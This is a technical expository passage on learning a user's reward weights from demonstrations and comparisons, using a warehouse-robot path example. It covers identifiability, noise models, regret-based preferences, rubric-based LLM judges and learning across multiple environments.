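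Ties can make even the region unclear. A user with weights (10, 15) is indifferent between A and B. If they always take A, their demonstrations look the same as those of a user with weights (15, 15), for whom only A is optimal. A robot that inferred (10, 15) for the second user might take B, which would be 10 seconds worse for that user. Skalse and Abate's guarantee for demonstrations therefore assumes that the person takes every optimal action at least some of the time.

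Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Users with weights (12, 19) and (19, 12) both want A, so their demonstrations are identical, but they answer "B or C?" differently. The first picks B (64 against 87) and the second picks C (66 against 78). Error-free answers to all six questions about the four paths place a user in one of the 16 ranking cells, and the robot can then learn nothing more from these paths. The cell that contains (12, 19) covers a sixth of the square, and a user at (11, 13) gives the same six answers.

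A robot that could invent paths could learn more about the weights. It could describe a path that drives one unit in zone 1 and takes s seconds less than A, then vary s to find where the user's answer changes, which is at s = w1. By halving the range with each question, it could narrow w1 from a range of 20 to less than 0.1 with eight error-free answers. But the user would have to answer questions about paths that don't exist.

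Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that a learner can recover a user's weights efficiently if it picks its own questions. A learner that has to take whatever comparisons it receives can efficiently learn to predict the user's further answers, but for many distributions of questions it can't recover the weights, even if the answers contain no errors.

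### When mistakes add information

An error-free answer shows which path is better but not by how much. Mistakes can supply the missing information if people make fewer of them when the gap is larger. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one path over another (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) equal β times the difference in cost, where β measures how reliable the user is. Here are the three questions that involve A, for the user with weights (4, 12) and β = 0.1:

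| Question | How much more the other path costs than A | Log-odds of choosing A | How often the user chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 2·w1 − 20 = −12 | −1.2 | 23% |
| A or C? | 3·w2 − 30 = 6 | 0.6 | 65% |
| A or D? | 2·w1 + 3·w2 − 40 = 4 | 0.4 | 60% |

For any weights, the cost difference for D is 10 more than the sum of the differences for B and C. The robot can therefore subtract the log-odds for B and C from the log-odds for D to get 10·β. Here that is 0.4 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.0, so β = 0.1. Dividing the log-odds for B and C by β gives their cost differences, −12 and 6 seconds, from which the robot gets w1 = 4 and w2 = 12. With unlimited answers to three questions, it would know both weights exactly.

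The log-odds would no longer reveal β if D took 10 seconds instead of 20, because the cost difference for D would then always equal the sum of the other two differences. On all six questions, a user with weights (4, 12) and β = 0.1 would choose each path exactly as often as a more reliable user with weights (7, 11) and β = 0.2.

It also takes far more answers than the two or three needed to identify the region of a user who makes no mistakes. On the original map, 100 answers to each of the three questions would give standard errors of about 1.8 for w1 and 1.3 for w2.

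If users instead have a fixed accuracy p, their mistakes contain no information about the size of a gap. With p = 0.9, the user with weights (4, 12) and the colleague with weights (8, 18) both choose A over B 10% of the time and choose A over C and over D 90% of the time. Unlimited answers would reveal p and the user's ranking cell, but nothing about where in the cell the weights lie.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. If mistakes depend on the gap as the Bradley–Terry model describes, noisy comparisons reveal strictly more about a reward than error-free ones. They stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

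A claim that comparisons identify a user's weights therefore depends partly on an assumption about how people make mistakes. Suppose the robot assumes the Bradley–Terry model, but its users have a fixed accuracy. From the three questions about A, it would calculate weights of (5, 13⅓) for both the user and the colleague, whatever p was, and more answers would only make it more certain. It would still correctly take B for both of them. Asking "C or D?" would reveal the error. C and D tie at (5, 13⅓), so the robot would expect evenly split answers, but each person would choose the option they prefer nine times out of ten.

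A check like this tests the noise model and the weighted sum together, so a failure doesn't show which of them is wrong. Economists have the same difficulty. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about the noise. In the working-paper version, they add that this makes it impossible to test the structure of the noise independently of that of the preferences. They propose recording how long people take to answer. If the response times meet a simple condition, which standard models of choice satisfy, researchers can infer preferences without assuming anything about the distribution of the noise.

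Finding the user's best option requires a weaker assumption than finding their weights. Repeated questions can identify the best option as long as the user is right more often than wrong on every pair, whatever the exact form of the noise. Skalse and Abate prove something similar for demonstrations. Suppose a learner assumes that a person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. The learner still finds the optimal policies if the person behaves differently, as long as they take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about β. A learner that assumes perfect demonstrations needs its model to be exactly right.

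Experiments also suggest caution about treating noise as a benefit. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), policies performed far worse when their rewards were learned from people's noisy stated preferences than when they were learned from error-free answers. The rewards learned from noisy preferences still predicted held-out comparisons accurately, and for two kinds of noise they did so at least as well as those learned from error-free answers. They resembled the true rewards on the behaviour in the training data but failed when the policies moved away from it.

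### Matching the data to its use

Whether it matters that the weights stay unknown depends on what the robot will do with its estimate. Skalse and colleagues give a general test for this. Two rewards belong to the same *data group* if they would produce the same data, so that no learner could tell them apart, and to the same *use group* if they would give the same result in the intended use. The data are sufficient if every data group lies inside a single use group, because all the rewards that fit the data then give the same result.

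For the warehouse, the test gives these answers:

| Unlimited data | Data groups | Enough for the best path? | Enough for the ranking? | Enough for the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | 4 regions | Yes | No | No |
| Comparisons, error-free or with fixed accuracy | 16 ranking cells | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise | Single points | Yes | Yes | Yes |

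(The first two rows ignore borders.)

Later calculations therefore can't recover what the data leave out. If the robot records only which path a user drives, it can't work out their ranking afterwards. Two sources of data can also complement each other. "A or B?" divides the square at w1 = 10 and "A or C?" divides it at w2 = 10, so asking both reveals more than asking either alone. Skalse and colleagues prove this for any two sources where neither is at least as informative as the other. But they also find that most common sources leave similar ambiguities within one task, so combining demonstrations with comparisons may add less than a designer would hope. They expect data from several tasks to reveal more.

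The test assumes unlimited data and a correct model of the user. It can show that a source will never be enough, but not how many answers are needed from a source that is enough.

Comparisons are enough to find the best path in the warehouse only because the robot knows which path it will get. Suppose it has to choose between A and a new route that turns into B or C with equal probability, depending on which aisle is open. Users with weights (4, 12) and (4, 18) both rank the four paths B, A, D, C. The new route's average cost is 57 for the first user, which is better than A's 60, and 66 for the second, which is worse. Because the two users rank the paths identically, the robot can't tell from their rankings which of them would want the new route. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues single out error-free comparisons as a notable exception among the sources they study, most of which are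 sufficient for finding an optimal policy.

The robot could ask about gambles directly. The user with weights (4, 12) is indifferent between A and a gamble that gives B one time in three and C otherwise, because the gamble's average cost is also 60. The robot can infer that C's cost is half as far above A's as B's is below it. A similar question with B and D gives another ratio, and the two ratios determine both weights even if the user never makes a mistake. But this works only if users judge gambles by their average cost, and Skalse and Abate note that people are often sensitive to risk.

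### A preference model that can't find the best policy

In robot learning, people often compare short clips of behaviour instead of whole paths. The usual model assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward, subject to Bradley–Terry noise. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that unlimited answers of this kind can fail to determine even the optimal policies.

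A user's choices between clips can fail to distinguish rewards that produce different optimal behaviour. This is clearest in tasks that can end at different times, where adding 2 to a reward of −1 per step means a robot that should have finished quickly should now never finish. If both clips have the same number of steps, the change adds the same amount to both sums of rewards, so the difference between them stays the same. The noise in the user's answers depends only on that difference, so the probability of each answer doesn't change either.

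Skalse and colleagues seem to contradict this when they prove that the same noise model determines the reward of every possible step, but they allow comparisons between clips of different lengths, including a single step against an empty clip. Adding a constant to every step's reward would change the answers to those comparisons.

Knox and colleagues also describe failures with other causes. In one, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Yet in both cases, a person who compares the outcomes without error ranks the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss last. If each clip is only one step long, the answers also contain no information about the discount factor, which can change the optimal policy.

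Knox and colleagues propose an alternative model in which people judge a clip by its regret. The regret at each step is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken, and the clip's regret is the sum over all steps. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The usual model ranks the first clip higher because only the second car has lost any reward so far. The regret model ranks the second clip higher because its driver made the right decisions.

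Under the regret model, unlimited answers determine the optimal policies. A clip has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the clips that people rank highest show which actions are optimal. However, this relies on people who can already recognise optimal actions, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the model will fit less well where people lack expertise.

Knox and colleagues also tested both models on comparisons that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers made in a simulated delivery task. The regret model predicted the workers' answers better and led to policies that served their interests better. The choice between the models doesn't matter in the warehouse, where the robot compares complete paths with the same start and end. Knox and colleagues show that the models agree in such cases if the outcomes are certain.

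### Verdicts that hold for every remaining weight

A robot can rely on part of a user's ranking before it knows the whole. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, call one option *necessarily* preferred to another if it is at least as good under every value function that fits the user's answers. It is *possibly* preferred if this holds under one or more of those functions. As the user answers more questions, the list of necessary preferences grows and the list of possible ones shrinks, until the two lists are identical.

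In the warehouse, no preference holds for all possible weights at first, because each of the six dividing lines crosses the square. Suppose a user then picks A over B and A over C. These answers place the user's weights in A's region, where D always comes last, so five of the six pairs are settled and only B versus C is open. The robot can check whether a pair is settled by using two linear programs to find the smallest and largest cost difference that the remaining weights allow.

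A conclusion that holds for all weights can still depend on the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum. Greco and colleagues allow a wider class of functions, in which each feature has its own curve, so the second unit of something can count less than the first. For example, a user's delivery might be due in 25 seconds, and the user might not care how late it is after that. A, B and C are all late, so the user prefers A, which stays out of the zones. But they may like D best, because it arrives on time. Under the wider class, the first two answers no longer imply that A is better than D.

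In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply necessary preference to language models that judge written responses. Developers often give these judges a list of criteria, called a rubric, without specifying how much each criterion counts. If one response is more complete and the other is more concise, some weights favour the first and others favour the second, so the rubric doesn't determine a winner. Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge picks one anyway without stating the assumption about weights that its choice depends on.

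Their test, TradeoffBench, consists of simple tasks such as sums and unit conversions, with five pass-or-fail criteria. To rule out reading errors, the researchers gave the judges only a list of which response had won on each criterion. They told the judges to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, to report any conflict as underdetermined, and not to go by the majority of criteria. Six open-weight models, running without a reasoning mode, handled all 2,566 clear wins and all 289 ties correctly. But they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model.

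Many of these verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the labels of the two responses. In the 577 cases where a model picked the same response both times, it always picked the one that had won on more criteria. Choosing that way is equivalent to giving every criterion the same weight, which is only one of the weightings the rubric allows.

With reasoning on, the models tested broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that nobody has specified. When GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, read the responses themselves and had no rule for conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of 400 presentations, and in 119 of those it stated no assumption that would justify the choice. With the explicit rule it named no winners, but the required output format also changed, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

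Someone who needs more verdicts can assume a narrower range of weights and state that assumption. Pan and colleagues did this for a dataset in which people had scored conversations on four criteria and named an overall winner. If every weight lies between 0.2 and 0.4, any three criteria together outweigh the fourth by at least 0.6 to 0.4. This assumption let them settle 756 more comparisons. Of those with a clear overall winner, the verdict contradicted the person's judgment in 3.9%, compared with 0.9% of the verdicts that needed no assumption about weights.

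### Whether users have weights to find

This all assumes that there are true weights behind the answers. Pan and colleagues offer some evidence on this from a dataset in which raters compared responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. They took up to four of each rater's earlier comparisons in which the criteria conflicted, and found weights that fit them for 78 of the 80 raters. This is limited evidence, because raters had only 2.25 such comparisons on average, and it is easy to find weights that fit so few answers. With a limit of eight comparisons, no weights fit the answers of four raters.

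The fitted weights determined which option a rater should prefer in 106 new pairs, but the rater's own overall preference contradicted them in 16 of these (15%). Weights that fit a person's past answers can therefore predict the next one wrongly. There would have been no contradictions if the weights had been stable, the scores consistent and the answers free of mistakes, but the result doesn't show which of these conditions failed.

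People may also disagree about how to score the features themselves. Pan and colleagues compared raters' overall preferences with verdicts drawn from feature scores without using any weights. On the same 2,707 comparisons, the verdicts disagreed with the rater's preference 0.6% of the time when they used the rater's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when they used the average of three other raters' scores. A warehouse robot can measure the metres it drives in a zone, but a feature such as comfort would have this problem.

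A person's choices can change while their rewards stay the same. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the benefits 30, and the person divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. These choices would look inconsistent to a learner that assumed the usual discounting by γᵗ. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observation of such a person is generally not enough to determine which policy would be optimal for them under the usual discounting.

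Greco and colleagues' view of preference learning depends less on weights existing beforehand. In their method, users see what their answers imply and can then add to the resulting ranking or contradict part of it. The weights summarise what a person has said so far, which the person can revise. This answers much of the objection, but if there are no true weights, there is no fixed standard for measuring regret.

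Missing features are harder to deal with. Greco and colleagues require that two options with the same measurements be equally good for the user, and a robot can't always detect when this fails. For example, the user who dislikes path B's blind corner might find it as bad as 15 extra seconds. With weights of (4, 12) for the two zones, their real ranking is A, B, D, C, which no weights in the robot's model can produce. But a robot that has been told "A over B" and "A over C" treats the order of C and D as settled, so it never asks the user to compare them, which would reveal the problem.

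If both B and D pass the corner, no question about these four paths can reveal that the corner matters to the user. The user's costs are then 60 for A, 63 for B, 66 for C and 79 for D, and the weights (11.5, 12) reproduce all four exactly. The robot would take A, which is the user's best path, but its learned weight for zone 1 would be almost three times the user's actual weight. If a mirror then made the corner safe, the user would want B again, but the robot would keep taking A.

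## When the task changes

An equivalence region groups weights by the best path for one task, so when the task changes, the regions change but the user's weights stay the same. Suppose the warehouse robot also has to drive back through other aisles, where it has two paths. Path F takes 50 seconds and avoids both zones. Path G takes 44 seconds and drives one unit in zone 1, so its cost is 44 + w1. (These letters replace the F and G of earlier examples.) The two paths tie at w1 = 6.

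Users with weights (4, 15) and (9, 15) both want path B on the way out. On the way back, the first user wants G (48, against 50 for F) and the second wants F (50, against 53 for G). A robot that stopped asking once it was sure of B's region might have settled on (4, 15) for the user at (9, 15). It would take that user's best path out but return by G, which comes to 53 for them instead of 50.

Learning the full ranking of the outbound paths wouldn't prevent this. Users at (5.5, 15) and (9, 15) both rank them B, A, C, D, but the first wants to return by G and the second by F.

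### Regions for both trips

To serve both trips, the robot has to group weights by the pair of best paths. This grouping is called the common refinement of the two divisions, because it keeps every border from both. The line w1 = 6 misses the regions of A and D but cuts those of B and C, so four regions become six:

| Best path out | Best path back | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| A | F | 25% |
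| B | F | 11.3% |
| B | G | 19.9% |
| C | F | 33.7% |
| C | G | 1.8% |
| D | G | 8.3% |

The robot can already determine the return path of a user it has placed in the region of A or D, but it must ask a user in the region of B or C one more question.

Some new tasks add no regions. If another warehouse had the same four paths with every time and distance doubled, its borders would be in the same places. But tasks with different trade-offs add borders, so grouping weights saves fewer answers. If 199 two-path trips had borders at w1 = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 19.9, and another 199 had borders at the same values of w2, together they would divide the weights into 40,000 squares. Finding the right square would take as many answers as learning each weight to within an interval of 0.1, so grouping would not reduce the number of answers needed.

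With this many borders, however, a robot that chooses weights in a neighbouring square makes only small mistakes. If w1 is off by 0.1, the user loses at most 0.1 seconds for each unit by which the two paths differ in zone 1. A robot with many tasks can therefore ask fewer questions by tolerating a small regret than by looking for the exact region.

### Does good performance carry over?

In their work on maximum regret, Wilde and colleagues tested whether a robot's error in one scene predicts its error in others. They drew 40 random users for their driving simulation and 200 estimates of each user's weights. They compared each estimate's weight error and its path error in a training scene with its path error in five test scenes, where the other car started from a different position. Path error in training correlated with path error in testing at 0.92, while weight error correlated with it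 at only 0.28. With the larger set of driving features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

In the Mobile task, where a robot crosses a map with marked areas, neither training error predicted the error on trips between other places. The researchers attribute this to the task's local features. A trip through one part of the map gives no information about how much the user minds an area in another part, whereas speed and distance from other cars matter in every driving scene.

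Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove a more pessimistic result. However close to optimal a robot's reward is in training, it can earn an arbitrarily small share of the best possible reward on some test tasks. In the warehouse, for example, suppose the robot has learned (0, 15) for the user whose weights are (9, 15). Path B is optimal under both sets of weights on the outbound trip, so the robot does perfectly there. On a new trip, it can take 50 seconds outside the zones or 49 seconds with 100 units in zone 1. It picks the second path to save a second, which gives a penalty of 949 under the user's weights instead of 50. Adding more units in the zone would make the ratio arbitrarily worse.

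When features and weights can't be negative, the limit on the cost ratio described earlier holds for every task, because it depends only on the weights. A robot that has learned (4, 15) for this user will never take a path that costs more than 9/4 times the best one. But success on the outbound trip doesn't guarantee any such limit, because B's region includes weights with w1 = 0.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora also give a less extreme example, using the robot with a limited turning circle. Of the two estimates that were equally far from the user's weights, the one with a regret of 0.08 on the first trip had a regret of 0.17 on another trip. The one with a regret of 0.52 on the first trip produced the user's best path on that other trip.

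They then measured the correlation between training and test reward separately for each user and pair of tasks:

| Robot | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle with a limited turning circle | 0.44 | −0.50 | 0.97 |
| Car in the driving simulation | 0.48 | −0.57 | 0.90 |
| Robot arm serving drinks | 0.80 | −0.21 | 1.00 |

Both papers used the driving simulation, but one reports a correlation of 0.92 and the other an average of 0.48. At least three differences in method probably contribute to the gap.

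One difference is how the researchers combined users. Wilde and colleagues give a single correlation for all 40 users, which also reflects differences between users. Suppose one user's path errors are always between 0 and 0.1 and another's are always between 0.9 and 1. Even if training and test errors were uncorrelated for each user alone, the correlation for both together would be above 0.99. Wilde and Alonso-Mora's averages leave out this effect.

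The two studies also drew their weights differently. Wilde and colleagues drew theirs from all directions, including negative values, so some estimates rewarded the car for leaving its lane. Such estimates do badly in almost any scene, which raises the correlation. Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew every weight between 0 and 1, so their estimates all rewarded and penalised the same things. They differed only in the trade-offs, whose effect is more likely to depend on the scene.

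Finally, the earlier test scenes changed only the other car's starting position, while the later study generated its tasks at random.

Neither paper separates these effects. The separate correlations are more relevant to a designer who wants to know whether a robot that does well for a user on one trip will do well for the same user on the next. They suggest that it often will, but one trip is weak evidence. In the driving simulation, the order of the estimates carried over better than the size of their errors, with an average rank correlation of 0.76.

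Very accurate weights carried over in the earlier driving study, where estimates with a weight error below 0.01 (an angle of about 11 degrees) had no path error in the test scenes. The two estimates for the vehicle with the limited turning circle were about that close to the user's weights, but each led to a worse path on one of the two trips. How accurate the weights need to be therefore also depends on the task.

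Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend testing on several tasks, possibly ones chosen to expose the worst errors. They also suggest adjusting an estimate after learning so that it keeps its training reward but does as well as possible in the worst case on a test task. In a task with a finite list of paths, that can mean moving the estimate within its equivalence region.

### Using another task to learn more

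The user's choice between F and G shows whether their w1 is above or below 6, which the robot can't learn by watching them take B on the way out. A robot that could choose the trip could learn even more by picking one with a return path costing 45.3 + w1, which would tie with F at w1 = 4.7 and divide B's region almost exactly in half.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why a learner can't identify a reward. They consider rewards that depend on the state, in tasks that never end. Some rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment, where an environment is a decision process without its reward. These rewards differ only by a positive factor and an added constant, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Other rewards look the same in the environments the learner has tried, but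 the learner can distinguish them by trying a new one.

If the learner can design any environment it likes, it can find the reward of every state in two stages:

1. It pairs up the states and lets the person stay in one or move to the other. The preferred states go on to the next round, as in a knock-out tournament, until one is left. A second tournament finds the worst state.
2. In every other state, it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. It adjusts the odds until it finds where the person's choice changes.

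Every state takes part at the same time, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough (seven for each tournament and seven for the gambles). The task is harder than this number suggests, because the learner sees what the person would do in all 100 states of each environment. The person also has to act in environments where a single step can lead to any state.

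Amin and Singh also studied a learner that can only place walls in a 10 × 10 maze. It samples ten candidate mazes and picks the one that should rule out the most rewards in the worst case. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5 even for the best of many variants. This selection rule is volume removal applied to environments, so the learner may still use mazes to resolve differences between rewards that would never change what the robot does.

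### Learning from surprises

Usually the robot doesn't get to choose its tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) covers the case where an opponent chooses them. The robot proposes a policy for each task, and the person shows it the right one only if the proposal would lose more than ε. The robot keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the weights still possible and plans with the weights at its centre. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, cut by a plane through the centre. The robot then replaces it with the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

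Every correction shrinks the ellipsoid by at least a fixed factor, but the ellipsoid always contains a region of some minimum size around the person's true weights, so the corrections must stop. With d weights, there can be at most 2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε) corrections. If each weight lies between −1 and 1 and ε is 0.01, this is about 76 corrections for two weights and 10,700 for 26, however many tasks the robot faces. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of corrections that grows at least in proportion to d·log(1/ε).

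The result doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn the weights. If the same trip comes up every day, the robot may never learn more than one region, but it won't make mistakes on that trip. It refines its regions only when a new task exposes a large enough error. For example, with a tolerance of 2 seconds, the user at (9, 15) would correct the robot the first time it returned by G, and the robot would learn that w1 is at least 6.

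Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can't change the environment but can add a known reward. In the warehouse, the robot could add a penalty of r seconds for each unit driven in zone 1. Path B would then count as 40 + 2·(w1 + r) seconds, and the border between A and B would move from w1 = 10 to w1 = 10 − r. By varying the penalty, the robot could narrow down w1 without any new paths, as long as the user treated the penalty exactly like lost time. This works only if the options' features vary in every direction of weight space. For example, no penalty would reveal how much a user minds a loading bay that every route crosses equally.

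### When several environments settle the weights

If people choose better actions more often, in a known way, the conditions for identifying a reward can be stated precisely. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the learner knows exactly how often each expert takes every action. One expert's behaviour then determines the reward except for one free number per state, the same freedom that shaping allows. But a shaping term that has no effect on behaviour in one environment can change it in another, where the same actions lead to different states.

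When two experts share a reward but act in different environments, the learner has a set of free numbers for each expert, one for each state, and must choose them so that both sets give the same reward. With 20 states and 5 actions, that makes 100 linear equations in 40 unknowns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the experts' behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant exactly when 39 of the equations are independent. In general, the required number is one less than twice the number of states. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one discounts the future more than the other. The reward is easier to identify if it is restricted to a weighted sum of a few features.

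A learner can't identify the whole reward, however many experts it observes, if part of the state, such as the weather, changes by itself. If a user likes rain, they get that reward whatever the robot does, so nobody's behaviour reveals it. This does no harm as long as the robot can't control the rain. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward that fits two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment, even if the learner can't fully identify the true reward.

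Experts can also differ in how reliable they are. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that comparisons can still identify the reward up to its scale if the experts are linked by pairs of options that they have both compared. On a shared pair, the gap in reward is the same for both experts, so the ratio of their log-odds gives the ratio of their reliabilities. Reversing the reward and the sign of every expert's reliability would produce the same answers, so identifying the reward also requires assuming that at least one expert isn't answering backwards.

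All of these results require the reward to mean the same thing in every environment. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore uses rewards that depend only on the state, because the effect of an action changes with the environment. The user's priorities must also stay the same. If a user minds zone 1 only when people are working there, what the robot learns on a quiet return trip can be wrong for a busy outbound one.

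Even when the equations have a unique solution, the data may barely determine it. Liu and Lin (2026) show this in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* for firms whose profits depend on what their rivals do. In principle, it can be enough to observe how a firm behaves when a rival's probability of entering a market is 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. But if the variation is ten times smaller, researchers need about a hundred times as much data, or ten thousand times as much for effects that depend on two rivals jointly. In their data on American airline routes, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations. The most precise estimate of an effect that depended on Southwest would have needed about 35 times as much data to narrow its uncertainty to the range of behaviour they observed. A robot that learns only from very similar trips has the same problem.

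### Choosing environments in recent work

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, extend Brown and Niekum's equivalence classes to several environments by collecting the inequalities from all of them. For complete, error-free demonstrations, this gives the user's region in the common refinement. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can't rule out all the wrong weights if another environment has feature differences that the first can't produce. In one of their examples, though, every reward that fits the first grid also fits the second, so teaching in the first is enough for both.

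Their method picks environments that together produce all the inequalities, then picks feedback within them. The learner had zero regret on grids it had never seen, while randomly chosen feedback left clear regret. With demonstrations, the method used 4.3 environments on average and random choice used 5.2, so most of the gain probably came from choosing better environments and feedback, not from using more environments. However, the teacher in these experiments knew the true reward, which a robot questioning a user would not know.

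Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner without that advantage. It first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then asks for demonstrations where the expert's behaviour depends most on the parts that are still uncertain. After the initial cycling, the bound on its loss in the worst available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In a new environment, the learner may also incur a loss that no amount of data can remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the training environments reveal.

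On a set of 100 mazes, a version without the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes whose goals were all unreachable. An expert who wanders evenly in such a maze reveals that the reachable squares are all equally good. In other tests with ten environments, choosing actively reduced the worst loss in unseen environments by 36% when some environments were much more alike than others, but by only 9% when all were about equally different. Choosing actively didn't help when all ten gave the same information about the reward.

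*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a full probability distribution over rewards and picks the environment with the highest expected information gain. This takes a lot of computation because the learner has to simulate what an expert would do in each candidate environment under each plausible reward.

### Keeping the region or the weights

A robot that will repeat one known trip only needs to learn which region the user's weights are in, and learning more would waste the user's time. The same is true for a known set of trips if the robot groups sampled weights by their whole list of best paths. Edge cutting then works as before, with these lists in place of single paths. If some trips are rare, average regret is a better target, because with this grouping a mistake on a yearly trip counts as much as one on a daily trip.

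If new trips will come up, the robot should keep its posterior, its probability distribution over the weights given the user's answers. Suppose the user has chosen B over each of the other outbound paths without error, and all weights in B's region are equally likely. The robot can then calculate a 64% chance that the user wants to return by G. Taking G would lose 0.7 seconds on average and 4 at most, while F would lose 1.9 on average and 6 at most. The robot can take G for now, or ask about F and G if it expects enough return trips to make the question worthwhile.

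A robot that had kept only (4, 15) would also take G, but it could not detect that the choice was uncertain. One that had stored only a probability for each outbound region, as in the 2019 method, could recover the same figures here by assuming that all weights in B's region were equally likely. In general, though, it would have lost any information from earlier answers about where the weights lay within each region.

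The robot can keep the posterior without asking more questions. It can choose its questions for today's trip and save the answers, since each answer gives information about the weights that stays valid on other trips. When the map changes, the robot runs the planner again on its sampled weights and regroups them by their new best paths. With 1,000 samples, this takes 1,000 planner runs and none of the user's time.

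Saved answers help less when the features are local. If the robot has asked only about zone 1, its posterior for w2 is still as wide as its prior, and it will need to ask new questions for a trip past zone 2. It can at least detect this from the posterior before it sets off.
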